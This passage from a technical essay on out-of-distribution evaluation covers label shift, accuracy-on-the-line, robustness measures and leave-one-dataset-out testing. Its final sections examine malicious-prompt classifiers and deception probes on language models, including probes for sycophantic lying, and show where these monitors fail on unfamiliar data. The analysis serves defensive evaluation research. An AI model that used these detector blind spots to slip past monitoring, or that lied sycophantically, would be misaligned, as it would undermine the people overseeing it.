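In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly attributed most of the loss to X. Giving the older people more weight raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data had no older people at all, reweighting was impossible, but adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

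The method also helps explain why some attempts at domain adaptation fail. One popular technique trains a network so that its internal features look alike for source and target. Cai and colleagues found that, on satellite images, this reduced the loss due to a change in the features but increased the loss due to a change in how features relate to labels, and it did not improve overall accuracy on the target. In terms of the bound, the technique reduced the divergence but apparently raised λ.

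Whole texts from two sources often overlap too little for this method, but Cai and colleagues point out that any property of the examples can replace X, including the label. If the label replaces X, the method measures label shift, and overlap is no longer a problem because both datasets normally contain every label. Step 3 then only requires counting how many examples with each label come from the target. This would be an easy first calculation for the hate speech datasets, although it makes sense only for a measure such as error rate, not for AUC.

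### Relabelling under one guideline

Relabelling some of the data checks the labelling rule more directly. A researcher could mix a few hundred texts from each dataset, hide their origin, and have the same people label them all under the source's guidelines. If a model scores 85% on the source and 65% on the target, but 78% against the new target labels, then about 13 of the 20 points come from the labels and the other 7 from the text or its difficulty. The relabelled source texts are the control, like the new Wikipedia set for SQuAD. If their new labels often differ from the old ones, the new annotators are not reproducing the source's rule, and the 13-point estimate is unreliable.

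*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a partial check of this kind within a single dataset. The paper's classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 problematic. For example, some posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled hate speech had no clear target. Even if the classifier were right in all 335 cases, its accuracy would rise only from 69% to 86%.

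That is an upper limit, and the check was also one-sided. The reviewers looked only at posts where the classifier and the label disagreed, so they could find wrong labels that had lowered the classifier's score but not wrong labels that it had matched. In a fair check, reviewers would label a random sample without seeing the old labels or the classifier's answers. They would also need guidelines clear enough for new annotators to follow, which rules out the 23 hate speech datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey that give no definition, unless their makers can supply one.

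## Whether one test source predicts another

A researcher who traces a drop in performance to the text rather than the labels has still measured that drop for only one source and one target. Anyone who plans to use the model on other text needs to know whether the result holds there too. That depends on how closely target scores follow source scores, and on whether models that do unusually well on one target also do so on others.

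### Accuracy on the line

For many pairs of image datasets, the source score predicts the target score almost perfectly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of model on one dataset, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to deep networks, and compared each model's accuracy on that dataset with its accuracy on a second one. (Miller also led the work on SQuAD Shifts, where scores had followed a similar trend.) For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a close reproduction of it, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

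The line is straight only on a suitable scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches distances near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

They also derived such a line for a simplified case in which each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. In the target, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their spread changes by a factor γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. For a linear classifier on data with many dimensions, a is close to 0 and b is α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the source gets about 81.5% on the target, and one with 95% still does better, with about 87.5%.

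The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models under test. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the linear relationship may not hold. This is a reason to expect challenge sets to behave differently from ordinary text.

The linear relation between source and target accuracy also fails under some ordinary shifts. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on a new hospital. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting target performance from unlabelled data, including one that relies on a similar linear relation for the agreement between models. Most worked for artificial image corruptions but generally failed for natural shifts, although only two of the 29 datasets were text.

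### Effective robustness

If target scores usually rise with source scores, a method can improve the target score just by making the model better overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the source to 75% on the target and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher target score, but they would call the first more robust.

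Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model with the trend for ordinary models:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the source and target accuracies of model f, and β maps source accuracy to the target accuracy predicted by the trend. Suppose the trend predicts 70% on the target for a model with 80% on the source, and 79% for one with 90%. If the first model actually scores 75% on the target and the second scores 76%, their effective robustness is +5 and −3 points, respectively.

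A method can raise effective robustness (ρ) while lowering a model's accuracy on both datasets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the target accuracy with the method minus the target accuracy without it. A useful method should improve both measures. If a method cuts the second model's source accuracy from 90% to 60% and its target accuracy from 76% to 65%, and the trend predicts 52% target accuracy at 60% source accuracy, effective robustness is +13 points but relative robustness is −11 points.

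Like the target drop, effective robustness accounts for the target's difficulty, but without requiring a model trained on the target. Calculating it takes enough ordinary models to establish a trend, and the result means little if those models don't follow one.

### When better source scores go with worse target scores

The line relating source accuracy to target accuracy can also slope downwards. Suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 95% of source examples but only 40% of target examples, while reading the text properly gives 85% on both. A model that uses the shortcut for a share w of the examples scores 85 + 10w on the source and 85 − 45w on the target, so relying more on the shortcut raises source accuracy but lowers target accuracy.

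Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove that source and target performance can be inversely correlated in linear regression and show that this also happens in practice. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of the same network, higher source accuracy usually went with lower target accuracy, though the differences in source accuracy were small. The pattern was much clearer among classifiers trained to rely on different features.

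Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse correlation between source and target scores. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, with similar source scores and widely varying target scores. They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, and another in the natural language inference results published by Gokhale and colleagues. Gokhale and colleagues' results for question answering, where the shifts were milder, had a positive correlation.

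Teney and colleagues don't know how common such cases are, but the possibility complicates the cross-source test. Researchers are supposed to tune a model on source data alone, so if source and target scores conflict, they will pass over the versions that would do best on the target. The test still measures the performance a researcher without target data would get, but it can't show that a method couldn't do better.

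### Whether a benchmark with a line can expose shortcuts

If the shortcut in the earlier example were right for 90% of target examples instead of 40%, the target score would be 85 + 5w, so the models that rely most on the shortcut would do best on both datasets. The plot would slope upward, and a researcher who expects shortcuts to hurt OOD performance would wrongly conclude that the best models don't use them.

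In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues generalize this argument. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, whose link to the label doesn't hold everywhere, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. An earlier paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the link must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the target. Most of the leading OOD datasets in the 2025 audit still showed accuracy on the line, so Salaudeen and colleagues consider them unsuitable for revealing this reliance.

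Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model trained to find collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital with similar images, but would miss patients who had not yet been treated. Salaudeen and colleagues also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, the toxicity dataset, so the problem also affects text.

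When models' scores on the source and target fall along a line, this suggests that the target can't expose harmful shortcuts. The absence of a line doesn't prove that it can, because conflicting labels or a small, noisy test set could also break the pattern. A benchmark whose scores do fall along a line can still be useful to someone who only wants to know which model will do best on text like the target.

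A single line fitted to a whole dataset may also hide opposite trends within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, searched OOD test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. Some groups contained over half of the test set. Such a search will find some groups by chance, so their size and semantic coherence are better evidence of a real trend than their existence.

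### Three patterns in BOSS

Most of the studies above used images. For text, Yuan and colleagues plotted source scores against target scores for the datasets in BOSS. They varied the model's size, the number of training steps and examples, and the share of parameters that training could change. They found three patterns and one exception.

| Pattern | Example | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
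| Straight line, rising | Few-NERD to WNUT (names in Wikipedia, then in social media) | What the model learns about the task carries over |
| Two rising lines, the second steeper | SQuAD to AdversarialQA | The model learns shortcuts first and the task itself later |
| V shape | MNLI to ANLI (inference problems written to fool models) | Middling models get better at a distracting task, such as spotting shared words, which stronger models can ignore |
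| Falling lines (the exception) | Civil Comments to AdvCivil | The model relies more on shortcuts, which the attacks on the text remove |

The straight line was the most common pattern, appearing for every target in sentiment analysis and named entity recognition and for most in toxicity detection. Its slope was below 1, so the performance gap between source and target widened as models improved. Yuan and colleagues saw the second pattern in question answering and the V mainly in natural language inference.

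They did not test their explanations directly, and simpler ones are possible for the last three patterns. The bend in question answering may come partly from plotting raw scores, as Yuan and colleagues did. A straight line on the probit scale, with a slope of 1 and passing through their T5 model's scores of 93.1 on the source dataset and 51.2 on the target, predicts target scores of about 4, 11 and 27 for source scores of 40, 60 and 80. Plotted as raw scores, these points rise slowly and then quickly, without any change in what the model is learning.

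The way people made AdversarialQA could also produce a bend. Taori and colleagues saw a sharp one on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a particular network had misclassified. Networks weaker than that one did little better than guessing, while among stronger networks each extra point on the source came with at least eight on the target. They describe a similar case in text with Swag, a common-sense test filtered to defeat existing models. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and BERT scored 86% two months later. But filtering can't explain a bend on NewsQA, which wasn't filtered to defeat models.

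The V is small, since all the ANLI scores in the plot lie between about 28% and 38%. Guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so the models go from slightly below chance to slightly above it. One would expect models to fall below chance on problems written to fool similar models, so the distracting-task explanation is plausible, but even the best of these models can hardly do the task.

For AdvCivil, a change in label proportions could by itself produce a falling line. Suppose 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic. A program that ignores the text and calls a random share t of comments toxic scores 90 − 80t percent on Civil Comments and 20 + 60t percent on AdvCivil, so any change in t raises one score and lowers the other. These proportions are a guess, but they fit the results for two language models that Yuan and colleagues only prompted. T0 scored 10.6% on Civil Comments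 and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA, given examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These are almost exactly the scores a program would get by calling everything toxic and nothing toxic, respectively. Plotting the two classes separately would help distinguish label shift from reliance on shortcuts.

### From one target to another

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared models at equal source scores, using 14 datasets for sentiment analysis, natural language inference and question answering. They trained each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results, because two models rarely have exactly the same source score.

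Average results across test sources often predicted results on individual sources poorly. In sentiment analysis, larger BERT models were more robust on average but less robust when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. They did better on SST-2's single sentences but no better on IMDb's full reviews, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in length. In question answering, pretraining on more text made no difference on average but helped on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

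Taori and colleagues found a similar lack of transfer with images. Among models trained with special methods or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on a new set of ordinary photographs. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) studied the question most directly, using eight natural language inference datasets and two families of language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion).

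1. Remove the neutral examples from every dataset, since the makers of the datasets followed different annotation policies. The model then only has to say whether the first sentence entails the second.
2. Fine-tune a model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI.
3. At several checkpoints during training, score the model on the source, giving s, and on each of the other seven datasets. Call the score on target d at that checkpoint s_d.
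4. For each target, fit a smooth curve f_d that predicts the target score from the source score.
5. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the residual, e_d = s_d − f_d(s). This is how much better or worse the model does than its source score would suggest.
6. For each pair of targets, calculate the correlation between their residuals over the checkpoints, corr(e₁, e₂).

Suppose that at some checkpoint the curves predict 70% on one target and 60% on another, and the model scores 74% and 57%, so the residuals are +4 and −3 points. If the residuals have opposite signs at most checkpoints, the correlation is negative, even if both scores rise during training. Without steps 4 and 5, that shared rise could make almost any two targets look related.

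Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in how results on different targets correlate. Results on the same two targets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models, and they were similar whether the source was SNLI or MNLI.

Accuracy also varies a lot between targets. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would give 50%.

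| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general inference) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS (word overlap) | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI (written to fool models) | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (reordered words) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT appears to have learned inference well if it is tested only on MNLI, but to have learned nothing if it is tested only on PAWS. The ranking of the two models also depends on the test set, with OPT 16 points ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS. PAWS may be difficult partly because its makers labelled paraphrase rather than entailment, but OLMo2's score of 69.6% suggests that the labels are not the main reason OPT fails on it.

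The evidence on correlations is weaker than the evidence in this table. When a model stays near 50% on a target throughout training, as OPT apparently does on several, the residuals are mostly noise, so correlations between them would mean little. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a run provides fewer independent observations than checkpoints. And 128 examples seem too few for some models. After training on MNLI, OLMo2 13B reached only 61.2% on it, while the smaller 7B version reached 75.1%.

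The study also covers only one task, and it follows checkpoints within a run instead of ranking finished models. Two targets could rank finished models in the same order even if their scores fluctuate independently during training. Boglioni and colleagues chose their design to hold the pretrained model's size and quality constant, which Sun, Williams and Hupkes had not done in an earlier comparison of rankings. The result doesn't rule out that rankings agree, but it gives no reason to assume they do.

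### Differences between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data can give very different results on a target. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random choices in training. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on HANS problems that swap subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor".

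McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions perform equally well on the source dataset, and that which one a training run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues, who found that models that succeed on HANS's word-overlap problems and models that fail lie in separate basins. Within a basin, researchers can gradually change one trained model's parameters into another's without passing through much worse models, but they can't do this between basins.

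Results on ordinary targets can also vary a lot between runs when training data are scarce, though one would expect them to vary less than results on a challenge set like HANS. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, OLMo2 32B trained on 128 MNLI examples averaged 81.8% on SNLI, with a spread of ±24.8 over three runs.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the test set, because one of two equally good models can happen to get a few more of the sampled examples right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this from real differences between models, using 1,000 runs of each size of BERT on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. BERT-base's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error, over all the text that the test set represents, was 0.21. For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24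 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from differences between the trained models.

If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of s across runs, the difference between their averages over n runs each has a standard error of s√(2/n). With BERT-large's standard deviation of 2.24 points, this is roughly 3.2 points for one run per method and 1.8 points for three, so a one-point advantage would be very weak evidence in either case that one method is better.

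### No robustness method wins everywhere

Yuan and colleagues also used BOSS to compare ordinary fine-tuning with five methods meant to make models more robust. EDA adds copies of the training texts with random changes to their words. FreeLB makes small adversarial changes to the vectors that represent the words. Focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples, label smoothing discourages extreme confidence, and an ensemble combines several models. The table gives accuracies for sentiment analysis, with the best score on each target in bold.

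| Method | Amazon (source) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 |
| EDA | 91.7 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 75.8 |
| FreeLB | 91.4 | **47.9** | 47.9 | 76.7 |
| Focal loss | 91.0 | 46.2 | 50.1 | **76.8** |
| Label smoothing | 90.2 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 76.2 |
| Ensemble | 50.7 | 41.8 | **55.0** | 63.4 |

A different method scores best on each target. The ensemble scores highest on SemEval, five points ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, but it loses 12 points on SST and 40 on the source, so almost nobody would want to use it.

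No method beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three targets of any task. FreeLB came closest, scoring higher on 9 of the 15 targets. Its largest gain was six points on AdvCivil, where the test resembles the adversarial changes used in its training. It did slightly worse on the other two toxicity targets. Many of the differences are below one point, and Yuan and colleagues give only one score for each combination, so some of the wins may be due to randomness in training.

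Even a large gain in accuracy may not reflect any skill. EDA raised accuracy on ContractNLI, a set of inference problems about contracts, from 37.1% to 46.3%, but cut accuracy on MNLI from 89.4% to 65.6%. Two other models, T0 and an untrained T5 that Yuan and colleagues only prompted, scored almost the same as the EDA model on ContractNLI. Their two scores were identical to two decimal places, probably because both models gave the same single answer to every problem. The EDA model may have done so for nearly every problem.

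### What a single target can support

A score on one target can support a claim about how that model performs on similar text labeled under similar rules. If a researcher trains each method several times and one clearly scores higher, the result also supports a claim that this method is better for that source and target. It can't support the usual claim that the method "improves OOD robustness", because the improvement may be specific to that target.

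Chance alone would produce many improvements on a single target. Suppose five methods have no general advantage over ordinary training, and each is equally likely to do better or worse than it on any target. With one target, the probability that at least one method does better is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. If a method has to do better on all of three targets, the probability is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or about 49%, and with seven targets it is about 4%. These figures assume that the results are independent. Three sets of product reviews would provide weaker evidence than three unrelated targets because a method that suits one set probably suits the others.

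Failure on a new dataset is more informative than success. A model that has learned to recognise entailment should do so in any text it can understand, so one clear failure on a dataset with sound labels refutes the claim that it has. A success could come from a shortcut that works in both datasets. For example, OPT's 86.0% on MNLI was a success on a different dataset, but crowdworkers wrote sentences for both MNLI and SNLI, so the two may share annotation artifacts.

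## Training on several sources and holding one out

One remedy for shared shortcuts is to train on more datasets, since fewer shortcuts will work in all of them. Researchers who do this often pool the datasets, shuffle the examples and test the model on a random part of the pool. The test examples then come from the same datasets as the training examples, so the score doesn't measure how well the model would do on a new dataset. Pooling can also create a new shortcut, because a model may be able to guess an example's label from the dataset it came from.

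### Guessing the label from the dataset

Suppose a share π_d of the pool comes from dataset d, and a share p_d of that dataset's examples are positive. A program that recognises the dataset and always gives its more common label has an accuracy of:

Σ π_d · max(p_d, 1 − p_d)

A program can often score well by recognising which dataset a text comes from and giving that dataset's most common label. Recognising the dataset is usually easy, because the texts in different datasets differ in length, formatting and subject. In the hate speech datasets that Dang and colleagues mapped to two labels, such a program would label 94% of the texts correctly where hate is rarest and 83% where it is most common, without having learned to detect hate speech.

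The extreme case is a pool in which each source has only one label. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, a popular collection of real and fake news. All 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. Verma got a perfect F1 using only the "subject" field, because the real and fake articles never share a subject name. In a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

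Removing the duplicates and the agency's name lowered the F1 score of a simple word-counting classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981. Even without the 1,000 most informative words, it scored 0.926. The classifier seems to have learned to distinguish a news agency's style from that of other websites. Weekday names and "said" pointed to real articles, while "featured image" and "getty images" pointed to fake ones.

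Verma also split ISOT in stricter ways and measured average precision, or how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones. Training the word-counting classifier on older articles and testing it on newer ones barely lowered its score (from 0.9995 on a random split to 0.9964), presumably because each publisher's style stayed the same. Training on some subjects and testing on others lowered it to 0.9475. DistilBERT, a small pretrained Transformer, did better on the random split but lost 12.9 points on new subjects, while the word-counting classifier lost 5.2.

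Every classifier trained on ISOT had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57 on LIAR, a set of political statements rated by fact-checkers. These scores are barely better than guessing. LIAR is a harsh test, because its statements average 18 words and often can't be checked without outside evidence. Still, the result provides no evidence that the classifiers learned anything general about truth from ISOT.

### The leave-one-dataset-out test

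A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test keeps one whole dataset out of training:

1. Collect K datasets for the same task and map their labels onto each other.
2. Set aside one dataset, D_i.
3. Train a model, f₋ᵢ, on the other K − 1 datasets. Any tuning should also use only these.
4. Score the model on D_i.
5. Repeat until each dataset has been the one left out.

If M is the measure of performance, such as accuracy, the result for each dataset is:

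LODO_i = M(f₋ᵢ, D_i)

Researchers often average these K scores, but the individual scores are more useful for judging how badly a model might fail on new text. A LODO test is also closer to practice than training on one source, since people who build a classifier for real use normally train it on all the suitable data they can find.

The best comparison for LODO_i is the score that a model trained on all K datasets gets on unseen examples from D_i. Like the target drop, this comparison keeps the test data fixed. Comparing LODO_i with scores on the other datasets gives a kind of source drop.

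### The MRQA competition

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, by Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), describes an early large test of training on several sources. The organisers converted 18 question-answering datasets to one format, in which the answer is always a stretch of the passage. Teams could train on only six. They received some development examples from another six, and the organisers kept the identity of the last six secret. The final score was the average F1 on the 12 datasets not used for training. Unlike in LODO, the datasets never swap roles, so the result depends on one division of the datasets.

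Ten teams took part. The winning system, from Baidu, scored 72.5 on the 12 held-out datasets, compared with 61.8 for the organisers' BERT-large baseline.

| System | Training datasets | Development datasets | Hidden datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| BERT-large baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 |

Both systems did better on the hidden datasets than on the development ones, so the hidden datasets were probably easier. Differences in difficulty may also explain some of the gap between the training datasets and the others. To see how much target data would help, Fisch and colleagues trained the baseline further on the development examples from each of the six development datasets, mostly about 1,500 per dataset. Its average score rose by only 4.6 points, and it overtook Baidu's system on just one dataset. A better pretrained model helped more. The top three systems all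 used XLNet, a newer model than BERT.

One team tried to stop its model from relying on which dataset an example came from. It trained a second network to predict the dataset from the model's internal features, and trained the model to produce features that made this prediction fail. The method improved BERT-base by 1.9 points but BERT-large by only 0.4.

Systems that did well on the training datasets also did well on the held-out ones, and the ranking was mostly the same on each dataset. This is more encouraging than what Boglioni and colleagues found for checkpoints of a single model. But the competing systems' average scores differed by up to 16 points, and large differences are more likely to reappear on a new dataset than small ones.

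### Classifiers for malicious prompts

Companies use classifiers to flag malicious prompts, which are meant to make a language model do something harmful or ignore its instructions. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 public datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts, with about 105,000 examples in total. The main classifier was a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

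Fomin first used cross-validation, which splits the pool at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996, compared with 0.912 under LODO. Across four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets have an official test set. For each one, the table gives the Llama probe's accuracy with and without that dataset in its training data.

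| Dataset | Share malicious | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. Enron consists of ordinary office emails, and leaving it out of training raised the false alarm rate on them from 0.8% to 17.4%. This is probably because many of the other emails in the pool come from collections of attacks, so without Enron the probe could learn that emails tend to be malicious.

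Results also depended on the language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of one held-out malicious dataset, while a probe on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model detected none of it.

To test whether a probe could recognise the datasets, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each example came from, as researchers had earlier done with images. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

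Fomin then looked for features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and w_j(−i) is its weight without dataset i, its retention is:

r_j = min over i of [w_j(−i) / w_j]

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention of 0.5 or less. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

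Seven standard fixes changed overall leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included adversarial training like that of the MRQA team (+0.4), several ways of reweighting the examples, and setting the shortcut features to zero in another model (+0.7). Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst overall result, raising accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points but lowering it on another by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

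Fomin takes this as evidence that information about the dataset overlaps with information about whether a prompt is malicious. That is probably right, but some overlap would occur in any pool that, like this one, includes a dataset of only malicious prompts. A direction that identifies such a dataset also separates malicious prompts from ordinary ones.

### How much of the gap is due to the benchmark

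Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. Applied to the published sizes and class shares, the earlier formula gives an accuracy of 90% for a program that has only the dataset name for each example. If the program scored examples by their dataset's share of malicious prompts, its AUC would be 0.97. The cross-validation result of 0.996 is therefore much less impressive than it looks.

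Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, however. Jayavibhav and Qualifire contain both classes, and the probe still lost 25 and 18 points on them, though it lost almost nothing on Deepset and SafeGuard. Fomin also reports an average gap of 12.5 points over five mixed datasets, and 41.1 points after adding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. This analysis must have used a different set-up from the main experiment, where the probe's accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%. Its loss on BIPIA there was at most 37 points, which could not raise the average from 12.5 to 41.1.

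A dataset with both labels can still have this problem. ISOT contains both real and fake news, but the publisher reveals an article's label.

Leaving out a single-class dataset also changes the class balance of the training data. Without Mosscap, the malicious share of the pool falls from 47% to 41%, and without Enron it rises to 52%. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows how this can lower a score. When they held out single examples of random data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. Each time they removed a positive example, the share of positives in the training data fell slightly, so the model gave that example a slightly lower score. Fomin weighted the classes equally in training, which should offset most of this effect.

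A bigger problem is that the 0.912 is a pooled AUC. Fomin merged two similar datasets, trained 17 probes, each leaving out a different dataset, and ranked all their scores together. Forman and Scholz warn in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that this penalises classifiers whose scores are not on a common scale. Suppose one probe scores the malicious prompts in its held-out dataset 0.9 and the benign ones 0.6, while another gives 0.4 and 0.1. Each ranks its held-out dataset perfectly, for an AUC of 1. In the merged list, malicious prompts scored 0.4 fall below benign ones scored 0.6, so if the groups are the same size, the AUC is only 0.75.

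The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so the probes' scores were not on a common scale. In cross-validation, the five probes train on nearly the same mixture, so pooling their scores does little harm. Part of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from pooling scores that are on different scales. A shifted scale is still a problem for someone running a filter, who has to choose a threshold without labels from the new source, but it would be easier to fix than a probe that ranks prompts badly.

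Forman and Scholz recommend calculating AUC separately for each part and then averaging. This is impossible for the eleven single-class datasets, because AUC compares positive examples with negative ones. For the six mixed datasets, the separate AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. This range is more informative than the pooled AUC and confirms that the probe ranks examples badly in some unfamiliar datasets.

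### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers also use probes to detect when a language model is saying something false or lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added a dataset of sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and another where the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie.

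Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the domain it was trained on, and probes trained on any of the five ordinary domains transferred well to the others. The probe trained on the reversed dataset had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary domains, far below chance. Much of this failure is probably due to concept shift, since a true statement is honest in one dataset and a lie in the other. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each one as the best individual probe.

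A simple example shows how both results are possible. Suppose a probe weights each feature by how much higher its average is for true statements than for false ones. This difference is 1 in both datasets for a shared feature, but 3 in dataset A and −3 in dataset B for a local feature. A probe trained on A has weights of 1 and 3. On average, it scores true statements 10 points higher than false ones in A (1 × 1 + 3 × 3), but 8 points lower in B (1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)). If the probe is trained on equal amounts of both, the local differences cancel, leaving weights of 1 and 0, and true statements score 1 point higher on average in each dataset.

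A probe trained on one source can fail to transfer even if the two datasets share a useful feature. The probe may have relied on a feature that is specific to the training source and predicts the labels better there. The same applies to any cross-source test that trains on a single source.

Ying and colleagues tested their combined probe on new examples from the domains it was trained on, so its success is no evidence that it would work on a new kind of lie. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.62 on sycophantic lying. A shared direction can exist in the activations even if finding it requires examples from the target domain.

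They could explain nearly all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing the directions of two probes, a and b, with this measure:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. If a probe trained on the target is nearly perfect on the target, another probe whose scores closely follow the first probe's scores will also do well. Because the measure requires a probe trained on the target, it is better for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

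In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of a universal detector. They started with a probe trained on simple factual statements, with the language model told to be honest or deceptive. Its average AUC on ten deception datasets was 0.689, and its AUC on one of them was 0.374. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Changing the instructions used in training raised the average to 0.721 for the best single probe, and to 0.797 when they picked the best probe for each dataset.

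They conclude that users should choose a probe for the type of deception that worries them. The 0.797 is optimistic, because they chose the probe for each dataset after seeing its results on that dataset. Their comparison doesn't conflict with the result of Ying and colleagues, because probes that were each trained on one type of instruction can't show how well a probe would do after training on many types of deception at once.

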